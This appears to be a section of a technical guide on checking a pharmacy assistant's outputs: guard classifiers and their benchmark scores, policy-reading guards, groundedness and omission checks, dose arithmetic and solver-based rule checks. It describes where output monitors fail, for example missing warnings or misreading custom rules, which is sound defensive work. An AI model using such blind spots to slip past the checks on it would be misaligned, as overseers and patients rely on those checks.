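For the Labrador sentence, the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25. A threshold of 0.9 gets both of the original answers right, even though nobody listed the word "Labrador", but it misses the tortoise. A threshold of 0.75 catches the tortoise but also flags the storage answer, and no threshold gets all three right. Storing a sentence about reptiles would help, so this check's quality depends heavily on how well the examples cover the topic.

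Embedding similarity works better for detecting banned topics than unsafe recommendations, because embedding models often place a warning such as "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin" close to the advice it warns against. This does little harm for Rule 1, since a recommendation and a warning about a dog's medicine would both break the rule. But for Rule 2, on dangerous uses of a medicine, the check could flag warnings that customers need.

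There is no standard threshold, because cosine similarities are distributed differently in different embedding models. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a cutoff of 0.9 to remove near-duplicates from a dataset. That is probably too strict for detecting a topic, because sentences on the same topic can have little else in common. The pharmacy would do better to label a few hundred of its own outputs and see which threshold separates them best.

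### Classifiers trained on a fixed list of harms

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, established this approach for screening the inputs and outputs of language models. It is itself a language model, and it writes a verdict based on a list of harm categories.

Meta has since released Llama Guard 4, but other developers' guard models now outperform the series. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 across four sets of model responses of 70.8% for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 and 84.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The paper's own model, also called GLiGuard, scored 82.7% with only 0.3 billion parameters.

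GLiGuard's training data came from WildGuardTrain, a public collection of prompts and responses with human labels of safe or unsafe. GPT-4.1 assigned each unsafe item to a harm category, such as violence, self-harm or privacy violation. In training, the model gives each category a score *p* between 0 and 1. A loss function then measures how far the score is from the label *y*, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 if it does not:

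loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the category applies, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss over all examples.

To screen a new text, GLiGuard places the names of all the labels in front of it. An encoder, a type of model that processes a whole text at once and writes nothing, computes a vector for each label in the context of that text. A small network turns each vector into a single number *s*, and a standard formula converts this into the score:

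p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>)

The model marks a harm category as present if its score is at least 0.5. In a single pass through the encoder, it can check for 14 harm categories, classify the text as safe or unsafe overall, and detect whether the response is a refusal. On one A100 graphics processor, this took 26 to 73 milliseconds, depending on the length of the text. Qwen3Guard, which generates its verdict one token at a time, took 423 to 486 milliseconds.

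Small guards can be less accurate. On XSTest, the benchmark from the PL-Guard experiment, GLiGuard's F1 was 74.3%, compared with 94.7% for WildGuard, a larger guard. Zaratiana and colleagues read through GLiGuard's errors on prompts and found that it often reacted to single words. It labelled the question "Like a gun?" as violence, and a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime. Training therefore reduces the main weakness of word lists but doesn't remove it. The model also missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories.

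Some of the apparent errors were disputes about the labels. For example, GLiGuard flagged "How much is a fatal dose?", which the benchmarks count as safe, though a pharmacy would probably want to know if someone asked it.

None of GLiGuard's categories covers the treatment of animals. The closest is "regulated advice", meaning unauthorised legal, medical or financial guidance. A guard that applied this label strictly enough to catch the Labrador answer would also flag "Take one tablet twice a day", which the assistant is meant to say, while a looser guard would pass both. GLiGuard takes its labels as input, so the pharmacy could instead write its own label in front of the text. But Zaratiana and colleagues leave tests of other label sets to future work, so a label that GLiGuard wasn't trained on may not work.

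### What general guards miss in specialised fields

A guard can also fail within its own categories when judging the text requires expert knowledge. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for instructions on preparing a nutrient enema from parenteral nutrition solutions. No word in the request sounds violent or illegal, but these solutions are meant for a vein, and using them in an enema risks infection and a dangerous imbalance of salts.

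To build training and test data for finance, medicine and law, the researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful requests around them. Three models from different developers then labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least two chose the same category. The resulting test set has 2,275 items, 771 of them medical. These are the F1 scores of several guards on the medical responses:

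| Guard | F1 on medical responses |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 2.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 4.9% |
| Llama Guard (2023) | 23.7% |
| WildGuard | 62.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81.9% |
| ExpGuard | 86.2% |

The two commercial services at the top mainly target categories such as hate, violence and sexual content, so their scores probably reflect which harms they cover more than how well they detect those harms. A team would be badly mistaken to assume that turning on such a service screens its medical answers.

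ExpGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3 is harder to interpret. Its test data came from the same process as its training data, which gives it an advantage, and experts checked only the financial labels. When the researchers retrained ExpGuard without the specialised data, its F1 on requests across all three fields fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, but its F1 on responses fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%. So the specialised examples seem to help a guard recognise harmful requests much more than harmful answers. This may be because the dataset pairs requests with both compliant answers and refusals, which a guard can often tell apart without medical knowledge.

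This matters for the pharmacy because the assistant's most serious errors may come in answers to innocent questions, such as the warfarin customer's request for something for back pain. A guard's high score on answers to malicious requests is weak evidence that it would stop the assistant's false reassurance.

### Guards that read the deployer's policy

None of the fixed lists contains Rule 1, so the pharmacy could give the rule to a guard at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral both accept rules this way, and a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt can also apply the rule.

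Shieldstral takes three inputs: an instruction, a query and a document. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the researchers supplied their full policy as the instruction and the post as the document. They ran the model once for each of ten labels, with a query asking whether to flag the post under that label, and treated the post as safe if every score was below 0.5. For Rule 1, the pharmacy's query could be "Does this answer discuss medicines or treatment for an animal?" The score is the probability the model assigns to a violating verdict, rescaled as in PL-Guard.

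A capable model should get both pharmacy answers right. It has learned elsewhere that a Labrador is a dog, and the rule it receives includes the exemption for contacting a vet.

The best recent comparison of these guards is in *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing classifier from the AI company Reflection. The classifier learned its 14 harm categories in training and reads no policy. The paper compares it with seven open models. Six received the same 14-category policy as text, and Qwen3Guard used its own built-in categories. The test included 4,338 responses, of which 1,040 were harmful.

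Besides F1, the researchers measured how many harmful responses each model caught when its threshold allowed it to flag at most 5% of the safe ones. All the reasoning models ran at their highest effort setting:

| Model | F1 | Safe responses flagged by default | Harmful responses caught at the 5% limit | Computing per item, relative to Iris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 89.0% | 5.8% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
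| Shieldstral 3B | 71.0% | 4.5% | 65.7% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict mode) | 73.9% | 6.4% | 66.3% | 2.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 67.9% | 10.1% | 35.4% | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 64.7% | 8.6% | 31.0% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.3% | 12.8% | 31.0% | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 81.3% | 11.0% | 48.3% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.6% | 12.2% | 39.5% | 14.2 |

The general-purpose models do well on F1 and collapse at the 5% limit. By the time a reasoning model gives its verdict, it has usually made up its mind in writing, so its scores cluster near 0 or 1. DeepSeek flags 12.8% of safe responses by default. To get that below 5%, the threshold has to rise so close to 1 that it also excludes most of the true violations. Relaxing the limit to 10% raises GLM's catch from 48.3% to 87.0%. A team that wants to adjust its threshold therefore needs a guard with well-spread scores, and F1 alone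 won't reveal whether it has one. (In live traffic, where violations are much rarer than in this test, acceptable outputs could fill most of the review queue even at 5%.)

Reflection wrote both the policy and the test, and trained Iris on that policy, so the table's results favor Iris. On six public sets of responses, after Reflection removed items whose labels conflicted with its policy, DeepSeek averaged an F1 of 93.9%, Qwen3.8 93.4% and Iris 93.3%, though Iris needed far less computing. But Iris's 14 categories include neither animals nor medical advice, so it will probably let both the Labrador answer and the warfarin answer through. A less accurate guard that accepts the pharmacy's own rules as input is more useful for checking answers against them.

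### Does the guard apply the rule it was given?

A guard can return the right verdict for the wrong reason. If it flags text for looking generally harmful, it will do poorly on a rule like Rule 1, which forbids harmless content.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether models apply the policy they are given. They took texts that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply supplied policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. Shuffling the order of the rules, which should make no difference, also lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

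The pharmacy can run both tests in an afternoon. If its guard still flags the Labrador answer after someone deletes Rule 1, the guard isn't applying Rule 1.

A guard that passes may still do worse than a careful person, and the benchmarks don't measure how much worse. For example, *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests guards on rules supplied at run time in ten safety domains, has no human baseline.

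### The cost of reasoning

Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B more faithful to the policy, but it also made it about 35 times slower. Li and colleagues averaged results over two benchmarks of custom rules:

| Guard | Time per item | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.24 s | 69.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 8.38 s | 71.1% | 64.6% |
| LPG-4B | 0.75 s | 84.5% | 77.9% |

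LPG, a guard model, replaces written reasoning with ten internal steps. At each step, it feeds its last internal state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. It uses four steps to work out what the user wants and six to work out which rules apply. It then writes a short verdict that names the broken rule, such as "unsafe, policy 3". Staff can check the cited rule, but they can't read the steps that led to it.

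Most of LPG's lead in the table probably comes from its training, which included data from both benchmarks. On one of them, a version with the same training but no internal steps scored 68.1%, and adding the ten steps raised this to 72.2%. That gain of about four points, which takes well under a second, is a fairer estimate of what the technique adds. Full written reasoning reached 73.1% but took nearly five times as long as the ten steps.

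Another way to save time is to reason only about hard cases. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained a guard to predict, for each rule in a policy, whether the case is difficult, and to write out its reasoning only if so. On rules from categories held out of training, its F1 was 86.6% with no reasoning and 88.2% with either full or selective reasoning. Across all tests, it took an average of 2.6 seconds with no reasoning, 11.6 seconds with full reasoning and 7.5 seconds with selective reasoning. The tests covered users' messages, not models' answers.

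More reasoning doesn't reliably improve detection. In the same study, raising gpt-oss-safeguard-20b from low to high effort increased its time per item from 8 to 63 seconds and lowered its F1 on those rules from 86.7% to 77.7%. Ovalle and colleagues found that, at their 5% limit, the same model caught more harmful responses at high effort (35.4%) than at low effort (26.1%). But for Qwen3.8-27B, high effort lowered the share caught from 57.2% to 39.5%. Teams should test different levels of reasoning effort on their own outputs, starting with the lowest.

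### Training a guard for one rule

If a rule seldom changes and applies to thousands of answers a day, the pharmacy could train a small classifier for that rule alone. The obstacle is usually a lack of labelled examples. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, generate them from a description of the rule and a few unlabelled texts:

1. A model lists the ways in which cases can vary. For Rule 1, these might include the species, whether the text names a breed and whether it refers the customer to a vet.
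2. The system picks one variation and a label, and a model writes a borderline case to match.
3. An "advocate" model defends the label and never changes its position. Two judge models consider its arguments for up to two rounds.
4. If both judges accept the label, the case joins the training set. If not, the generator rewrites it in light of their objections or eventually discards it.

One of the rules tested was whether a text contains health advice. In one generated example, an assistant explained what a vaccine adjuvant does, and the proposed label was "no health advice". One judge initially objected that borderline cases should count as advice, but changed its vote after reading the argument that the answer gave information without recommending anything. A pharmacy that wants to restrict advice but allow explanations needs this distinction.

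The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, on 1,000 such cases. On 200 texts from an existing health advice dataset, its accuracy rose from 80% to 89%. The much larger GPT-4.1 scored 85% with the rule in its prompt, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 75%. The fine-tuned model classified eight more texts correctly than GPT-4.1, a gap that today's models might well close. The main reason to fine-tune is therefore cost, since a small model can match a large one on a single rule.

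The debate between the models seems to matter. In an ablation, training on unchecked cases reduced accuracy on human-made test texts from 85% to 58%, and training on cases that a single model had criticised and revised itself reduced it to 53%. But synthetic cases are easier to classify. The fine-tuned model scored 99% on synthetic health texts, ten points more than on the human-made ones, so the pharmacy should test any such guard on real outputs.

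A single model can also be trained to check many custom rules. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, PolicyGuard-4B, to judge whether a web agent's actions break a rule such as "Do not submit a form without filling mandatory fields". It reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for a Qwen model of the same size, and took 22.5 milliseconds per case. The four generations of Llama Guard scored between 42% and 58%. Violations make up 42.4% of the benchmark, so a model that flagged every case would score about 42% and one that flagged none would score about 58%. The Llama Guard models came close to doing one or the other.

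The researchers also tested whether a guard can spot trouble early, by showing it only the first *N* actions of a run. They cut runs that contained a violation down to between one and five actions and relabelled them. Accuracy fell as the guard saw more:

| Actions shown (N) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 91.0% | 86.5% | 84.4% | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9% | 82.0% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 56.9% |

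Wen and colleagues suggest that harmless setup steps obscure the early signs of a violation. A change in the mix of labels more likely explains much of the drop. Few runs can have broken a rule after one action (N = 1), so a guard that almost never flags anything would score very well at that point and get worse as real violations appear. Llama-3.2-3B fits this description, with an F1 of only 28% on complete runs. PolicyGuard-4B barely beats it at N = 1 but leads by 25 points by N = 5. The results don't show that extra context harms a guard, and since they concern clicks and form entries, they are weak evidence about half-finished prose.

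### Choosing a method

The pharmacy will probably need several of these methods. A pattern can catch customer numbers, and a general classifier can screen for self-harm and violence. A policy-reading guard can apply Rule 1 from the first day, and after staff correct its verdicts, they can help train a cheaper guard. Rule 2 is harder to check because the judge also needs the leaflet.

The times below come from different hardware and texts, so they indicate scale only.

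| Method | Kind of rule it suits | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list or pattern | Exact strings, such as customer numbers or withdrawn products | Microseconds per answer, plus upkeep of the list | Thin: Wen and colleagues used trigger words only to shortlist cases |
| Embedding similarity | Banned topics with many typical examples | One pass through a small model | Thin: Choi and colleagues used it to find near-duplicates, not violations |
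| Classifier with fixed categories | Common harms, such as violence and self-harm | 26 to 73 ms for GLiGuard | Strong for listed harms (Zaratiana and colleagues; Ovalle and colleagues), weak for medical answers |
| Policy-reading guard, no written reasoning | Custom rules that are new or change often | About 0.2 to 3 s | Moderate: Li and colleagues found that verdicts often ignore the supplied rule |
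| Policy-reading guard, written reasoning | Custom rules with exceptions, at low volume | About 8 to 60 s | Mixed: large F1 gain in Li and colleagues, small gain or a loss in Kazemi Rad and colleagues |
| Classifier trained for one rule | A stable rule that applies to many answers | About 1,000 synthetic cases and a training run, then a small model's running cost | Promising but narrow: Mazza and Levi tested four rules, one of them on health advice |

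## Checking summaries and advice for false or dangerous claims

If the assistant writes "twelve" instead of "eight" in a summary of the paracetamol leaflet, the summary becomes dangerous but stays polite and on topic. A harm classifier will give both versions almost the same score because it reads only the output, which doesn't show which number is right. A check can catch the error only by comparing the summary with the leaflet.

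*Groundedness* is how well a source text supports the claims in an output. A groundedness check can catch the wrong maximum, but it can't catch a missing warning or assess advice the assistant gives without a source, so the pharmacy needs further checks for both.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

Suppose the assistant summarises the leaflet like this: "Adults can take one or two tablets every four to six hours, up to twelve in 24 hours. The tablets work best on an empty stomach." A groundedness check has four steps:

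1. Split the summary into claims that each state a single fact.
2. For each claim, find the passage in the leaflet that bears on it.
3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
4. Combine the verdicts into one result for the whole summary.

After the third step, the check has these verdicts:

| Claim | Passage in the leaflet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An adult dose is one or two tablets. | "one or two tablets" | Supported |
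| Adults should leave four to six hours between doses. | "every four to six hours" | Supported |
| Adults can take up to twelve tablets in 24 hours. | "no more than eight in 24 hours" | Contradicted |
| The tablets work best on an empty stomach. | None | Not addressed |

Splitting sentences into single facts can introduce errors. In "If you weigh under 50 kg, take one tablet at a time", the condition has to stay attached to the instruction, or the check will test a claim that the assistant never made. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a system that looks for gaps in hospital summaries, worked with whole sentences partly because a model that extracts single facts can drop or alter clinical details. The drawback is that a sentence with three facts gets only one verdict.

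Embedding similarity works well for finding the passage. It tends to match advice with warnings against it, which is a drawback for Rule 2 but useful here. However, the best match may not be the only relevant passage. For example, the dosage section of an ibuprofen leaflet supports "Adults can take one tablet", but the exception for people on warfarin is in a different section. Most leaflets are short enough to give to the judge whole.

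Early systems used entailment models, which are small models trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* how SummaC adapted these models to summaries in 2022 by comparing single sentences, which are closer in length to the models' training examples. In 2024, MiniCheck showed that a small model trained on synthetic data could check claims about as accurately as GPT-4. Many teams now prompt a general-purpose model instead.

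Whichever judge the pharmacy uses, "not addressed" has to count as a failure. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a faithfulness score that penalises only contradictions. Answers written without retrieved passages scored 0.978 because they had nothing to contradict, while answers based on passages scored about 0.90.

It also helps if the judge returns the passage it relied on. The pipeline in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) links each suspicious fragment to evidence in the source, whereas many other detectors return only a score or a highlighted phrase. A pharmacist who sees "up to twelve" next to "no more than eight" can resolve the discrepancy in seconds.

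### Taking the minimum or the average

Suppose a judge scores each claim in a summary from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). If nine claims score 0.98 and the false maximum scores 0.05, the average is 0.89, which would pass most thresholds, but the minimum is 0.05. Padding the summary with more true sentences raises the average further. SummaC's simplest version averaged over sentences. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, gave each answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received, which amounts to taking the minimum.

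The minimum also has a drawback, because one wrongly flagged claim fails the whole summary. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of true claims, and its errors are independent, a correct summary with 20 claims has a 33% chance of failing (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>).

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured this drawback on medical summaries. They set thresholds so that at most 15% of documents would contain an unsupported sentence that went unflagged. Systems that met this target by rejecting whole summaries, based on either the minimum or the average sentence score, rejected 28% to 84% of them, including many without errors. A system that flagged individual sentences met the same target by flagging 8% to 24% of sentences.

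A hospital that needs the draft should therefore flag sentences. The pharmacy can take the minimum for summaries and accept some needless rejections, because it can always show the customer the leaflet instead.

### A supported summary that permits an overdose

Another medicine's leaflet tells patients to leave at least 4 hours between doses and to take no more than 4 doses in 24 hours. The assistant's whole summary is "Leave at least 4 hours between doses."

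The leaflet supports the summary's only claim. But a reader who follows the summary could take a dose at midnight, 4 am, 8 am, noon, 4 pm and 8 pm. That is 6 doses in 24 hours, two more than the leaflet allows.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check | Pass | The summary is a string of permitted length. |
| Harm classifier | Pass | The wording is ordinary dosing advice. |
| Groundedness, minimum | Pass | The only claim has the leaflet's support. |
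| Groundedness, average | Pass | With one claim, the average equals the minimum. |
| Required facts | Flag | The maximum of 4 doses is missing. |

To build the required-facts check, a pharmacist first lists the facts that every summary of this leaflet must contain. The software then runs the same judge in the opposite direction, with the summary as the source and each required fact as the claim:

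| Required fact | Does the summary support it? |
|---|---|
| Leave at least 4 hours between doses. | Supported |
| Take no more than 4 doses in 24 hours. | Not addressed |

The check flags the summary if any required fact lacks support. The summary "Leave at least 4 hours between doses, and take no more than 4 doses in 24 hours" passes in both directions. The pharmacy needs to check both directions because a summary could include every required fact and then add that the medicine is safe with alcohol.

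For doses, ordinary arithmetic offers a second safeguard. This function works out how many doses a summary would let someone take in 24 hours:

```python
import math

def doses_permitted(interval_hours, stated_max=None):
    by_clock = math.ceil(24 / interval_hours)
    return by_clock if stated_max is None else min(by_clock, stated_max)

doses_permitted(4)      # 6, but the leaflet allows 4
doses_permitted(4, 4)   # 4
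```

If the result exceeds the leaflet's maximum, the summary fails. The arithmetic is reliable, but a pattern or a model must first extract the interval and the maximum from the text, and that step can go wrong.

### How reliable omission checks are

Omissions may well be more common than unsupported statements. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-generated summaries of patient charts and flagged 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements. The gap was much smaller in another evaluation, of GPT-4's emergency department summaries, where 47% had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

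Judging whether a summary contains a given fact is surprisingly hard. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, built 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with a particular fact included in one summary of each pair and omitted from the other. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random summary with the omission as more suspicious than a random one without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a small entailment model, given the summary as the source and the fact as the claim, scored only 0.640.

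Their own method changes the fact in the source and measures the effect on a language model. If X is the source, X′ is the source with the fact altered and S is the summary, the method computes

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

where ℓ is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the summary. If a summary includes the limit of 4 doses, changing the leaflet's limit to 3 should make the summary less probable, so Δ should be large. If the summary omits the limit, Δ should be close to zero. Averaged over up to three alterations per fact, this scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four open models. But harmless rewording of the source also moved the probabilities. After the researchers subtracted that effect from a version with one alteration per fact, its scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, so much of the signal came from wording.

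These results are a reason not to use a small entailment model to check for required facts. Many of the facts in the test were reasons and qualifications from long meetings, so a strong general-purpose model may do much better on a fact like "no more than 4 doses in 24 hours". The pharmacy can test this by deleting required facts from a few hundred good summaries and counting how many deletions the judge flags.

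The method also needs someone to choose the facts. A pharmacist can do this once for each leaflet, but nobody can do it in advance for every patient's hospital record. Lin and colleagues used 5,000 hospital admissions with clinician-written summaries to train a model to predict which sentences in a record clinicians would include in a summary. For a new record, the system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks which of them the summary fails to cover. Two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. Of these candidates, 56% were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician, and 28% according to both. When a language model ranked the sentences instead, the figures were 33% and 7%.

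That test measures only precision, because nobody read the full records to count the omissions that the system missed. Bedi and colleagues aimed for recall. To keep the expected share of missed omissions under 15%, their system had to show reviewers most of the source in the three sets with the longest documents (62% to 72% of sentences).

### How well detectors find unsupported claims

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+, one of the more demanding recent tests. It contains 3,224 answers that three models wrote from supplied sources of up to 94,000 characters. As many as six people labelled each sentence, and 35% of the answers were unfaithful to the source.

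*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested judges on FaithBench, a set of summaries from ten models. Existing detectors had often disagreed about summaries of the articles in FaithBench, so it contains mostly hard cases. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that Microsoft built for meeting assistants. The judge scores faithfulness and completeness separately.

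| Test | Best result | Weak spot |
|---|---|---|
| TRIVIA+ (Chen and colleagues) | F1 of 69.4% | Best F1 was 62.1% when the source exceeded 5,000 characters |
| FaithBench (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*) | 84.0% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on good and bad summaries | A small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, managed only 60.8% |
| 90 meeting answers (Khairy and colleagues) | F1 of 83% | Changed numbers |

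The best detector on TRIVIA+ was a plain prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, but 40% of its flags were false positives. That model is from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. The weakness on long sources matters for the pharmacy, since many leaflets exceed 5,000 characters.

The labels are also imperfect. In training, Chen and colleagues' individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so each sentence needed several votes. Atasoy and colleagues re-examined cases from two older sets of news summaries where two models agreed with each other but not with the human label. Two adjudicators agreed with the models in 15 of 21 such cases in one set and 55 of 63 in the other. The adjudicators were members of the research team and could read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. Even so, some of the detectors' apparent errors are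 probably caused by wrong labels.

Planted errors can make detectors look better than they are, as Mazza and Levi's synthetic health texts did. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, an older benchmark for which a model was asked to write false answers, but the same approach scored 66% to 67% on naturally occurring errors.

### Changed numbers, dropped negations and the wrong leaflet

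Planted errors are still useful for comparing how often a judge catches different kinds of error. Khairy and colleagues altered correct answers and counted how many alterations their judge caught. It caught 97.9% of the alterations that credited a statement to the wrong speaker and 94.8% of those that reversed a claim, but only 78.6% of those that changed a number.

Other studies disagree about how hard it is to detect wrong numbers. *C2-Faith* (2026) altered single steps in models' written reasoning, and judges caught 93% to 95% of swapped numbers and operators. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector missed 46.6% of one class of magnitude errors in financial text, though the comparison with human labels covered only 50 samples. This may be because a wrong number in a chain of reasoning conflicts with the steps around it, while one in a summary may conflict with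 only one line of a long document.

Ordinary code can compare numbers exactly, but it has to identify what each number refers to. A script that only checks whether every number in the summary also occurs in the leaflet would probably accept "up to twelve in 24 hours", because many leaflets mention children under 12. The script needs to extract the 24-hour maximum from the summary and compare it with the leaflet's.

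A dropped "not" can turn a warning into a recommendation, as when "not recommended in the last three months of pregnancy" loses its first word. The rate for reversed claims suggests that a good judge will usually notice the error. The required-facts check can also catch it, because the summary no longer supports the warning on the pharmacist's list.

Neither check catches a summary of the wrong leaflet. Suppose a parent asks about paracetamol syrup for a child, and the assistant accurately summarises the leaflet for adult tablets. The summary passes both checks because the leaflet supports every claim and no fact on that leaflet's list is missing. A summary of an outdated leaflet can pass in the same way. These errors are easiest to catch before the text is checked, by comparing the leaflet's product code and revision date with the pharmacy's database entry for the customer's product.

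### Advice with no source text

When a customer asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the assistant may answer from what it learned in training, which carries considerable risk. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes a benchmark called NOHARM, in which 29 physicians helped set the standard for 100 clinical cases. The best model's advice could have caused severe harm 8.9% of the time, and the worst model's 24.5%. Clinical cases are probably harder than most questions at a pharmacy counter, so these rates may not apply to them.

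The simplest safeguard is to check the numbers in the advice against fixed limits. For each product and age group, the pharmacy's database holds the largest single dose, the shortest interval between doses and the maximum for 24 hours. Software extracts the same values from the advice and rejects the advice if any value is outside its limit. It should also reject advice with a missing value. The warfarin customer was told to take "two more if the pain comes back", which gives no interval.

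That rule would stop this particular answer, but it has no bearing on the interaction between the two drugs. For that, the pharmacy can look up every pair of medicines in a trusted reference:

1. Collect the medicines named in the question, the advice and the customer's record.
2. Convert brand names to active ingredients, so that Nurofen becomes ibuprofen.
3. Look up each pair in a table of interactions.
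4. If the table lists a serious interaction, withhold the advice unless it warns against the combination.

The first three steps need little or no judgment, but the last needs a model that can tell a warning from a recommendation. The lookup will miss any medicine that the customer didn't mention and that isn't on record.

A second model can review whatever the rules and tables don't cover. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested how well models find factual errors without a source to check against. They planted errors in encyclopedia passages and answers to factual questions, then asked 14 models whether each text contained an error. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84% in both Chinese and English. GPT-5.4 scored 63% in Chinese and 71% in English, and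 most of the other models scored between 50% and 70%.

The study also found that models that make fewer factual errors in their own writing tend to be better at finding errors in other text. Both tasks seem to draw on the same knowledge. If the pharmacy uses the assistant's own model to review the warfarin answer, the review may therefore miss the error because it relies on the same false information. A different and stronger model is a better choice, although two models can also make the same mistake.

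Giving the reviewer reference material should help more than asking it to think for longer. For five Qwen3 models, web search results generally improved error detection more than written reasoning did. The gains depended on the quality of the results, so the pharmacy should supply pages from its own medicines reference, but not the assistant's reasoning. Khairy and colleagues gave their judge only the transcript, the question and the answer, so that nothing else could bias its verdict.

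### Translating a policy into logic

Some advice depends on rules that interact, such as who qualifies for a refund or when a patient may take another dose. A pharmacy can translate its written rules into formal logic and check each answer with a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

The dosing example shows how this works. SMT-LIB is a standard language for such problems. Suppose a customer writes, "I took a dose five hours ago. Can I take another?" and the assistant answers, "Yes." The leaflet's rule and the customer's statement become:

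```
(declare-const hours_since_last Real)
(declare-const doses_last_24h Int)
(declare-const may_take_dose Bool)

(assert (= may_take_dose
           (and (>= hours_since_last 4)
                (< doses_last_24h 4))))
(assert (= hours_since_last 5))
```

The solver now runs two tests. It first adds the assistant's answer, that `may_take_dose` is true, and finds values that satisfy every statement, for example one dose in the last 24 hours. It then adds the opposite, that `may_take_dose` is false, and again finds values that work, for example four doses. Since both are possible, the answer depends on a fact that nobody has stated, and the assistant should ask how many doses the customer has taken.

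If the customer had mentioned four doses in the last 24 hours, the first test would fail, proving that the answer contradicts the rule. If they had mentioned two, the second test would fail, proving that the answer follows from the rule. The solver catches the gap that the groundedness check missed, without a separate list of required facts.

Amazon sells a service of this kind. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a policy document, and the service extracts logical rules and a list of variables. It also produces a report that links each rule to the sentence it came from. The customer reviews the rules and tests them on sample questions. When the service is running, a language model translates each question and answer into values for the variables, and the service checks them against the rules. In an AWS demonstration,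 an invented airline's chatbot tells a passenger that customers can change the name on a ticket at any time, even in person at the airport. The service marks the answer as invalid.

The service only reports its findings, so the application has to decide whether to rewrite the answer or ask the user for more information. The service needs the complete answer before it can start, and it supports only English.

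The solver's proof applies to the logical version of the answer, which a language model produced. If the model records "five hours ago" as five doses, the solver's reasoning will be sound but based on a wrong fact. A "valid" result also covers only what the variables capture. The AWS documentation gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the service may return "valid" for the claim. In the same way, the SMT-LIB rule above would allow another dose for a customer with liver disease.

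AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". This is the seller's best-case figure, so a pharmacy can't assume it for its own leaflets. Research on similar systems identifies translation into formal logic as a weak point. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), which has a model turn a policy into a logic program, warns that the program may not cover the whole policy and reports gaps in some of its own test domains. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains models specifically to translate questions and answers into SMT-LIB, which suggests that general-purpose models don't yet do this reliably enough.

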